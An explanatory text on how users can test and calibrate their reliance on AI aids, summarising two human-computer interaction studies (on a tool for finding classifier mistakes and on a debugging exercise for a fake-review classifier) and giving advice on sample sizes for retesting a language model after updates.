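Users who can test an aid do not have to wait for a new lesson when it changes. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011) built a tool for such testing, described in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* In their example, a researcher uses software that learns to sort interview passages into categories. The software keeps learning from its user, so its developers can't test every version.

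The tool suggests which of the software's decisions to check first. When the user marks one as right or wrong, the tool applies the same mark to similar texts that the software put in the same category. A bar shows the share of decisions marked so far, either by the user or automatically.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing what to check. One picked messages about which the software was least confident, another picked messages unlike those it had learned from, and the last picked messages with few informative words. Forty-eight people, none of them computer science students, tried all three methods and also searched without suggestions. Each time, they had ten minutes to look through 200 messages, 30 of which the software had put in the wrong category:

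| How the tool chose messages to check | Mistakes found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 |
| Unlike earlier messages | 10.3 |
| Few informative words | 10.0 |
| No suggestions | 6.5 |

Suggestions clearly helped, although even the best method left more than half of the mistakes undiscovered. Suggesting messages that the software was unsure about was also a poor way to find mistakes it had made confidently. For example, the software had filed a short question about a religious aviation group under computers. Only 9 of 24 people found this mistake when the tool suggested messages with low confidence, compared with 19 of 23 when it suggested messages with few informative words. Users should therefore also test some cases that the aid seems sure about.

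The automatic marks saved people a lot of work, but the approvals were much more reliable than the rejections. People made about 55 checks per session, which covered 117 of the 200 messages. The tool also made about 55 automatic approvals per session, and 92% of these were right, so it would have approved four or five wrong decisions that the user had not checked. Only 19% of its automatic rejections were right, but there were few of them and people could review them quickly.

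The tool could also warn users when the software had changed or received unfamiliar messages, by showing that their earlier checks covered less of its current work. This is the feature that matters most after an update, but Kulesza and colleagues tested only the first assessment of new software. They also counted the mistakes people found but didn't measure whether people then relied on the software more selectively.

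Users who find a system's faults do not necessarily rely on it more appropriately. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment with 234 participants, some of whom did a debugging exercise with a classifier that detects fake hotel reviews. They studied eight reviews in which coloured words showed what had influenced the classifier. They corrected the colours where they disagreed and judged whether the classifier's verdict was right, then got feedback on both. A control group did not do the exercise.

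The researchers expected the exercise to make reliance more appropriate, but it only made people rely on the classifier less. They suggest that people who saw the classifier's weaknesses early underestimated it, and that overconfidence in their own ability may have added to this effect.

The choice of practice cases may also have contributed. The classifier was wrong on four of the eight reviews, so anyone who took them as a fair sample would have formed a low opinion of it. The researchers chose the reviews by how informative the coloured words were and did not control how many verdicts were correct. Participants could learn that the classifier makes mistakes, but the cases may not have contained any pattern that would help them recognise later mistakes.

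A user who wants to test a language model can avoid some of these problems by drawing questions at random from their own past work, where they know the answers, and repeating the test after each update. Ten questions are too few, because a model that gets 15% of such questions wrong will still answer all ten correctly about one time in five. With 30 questions, a perfect score would happen less than 1% of the time.
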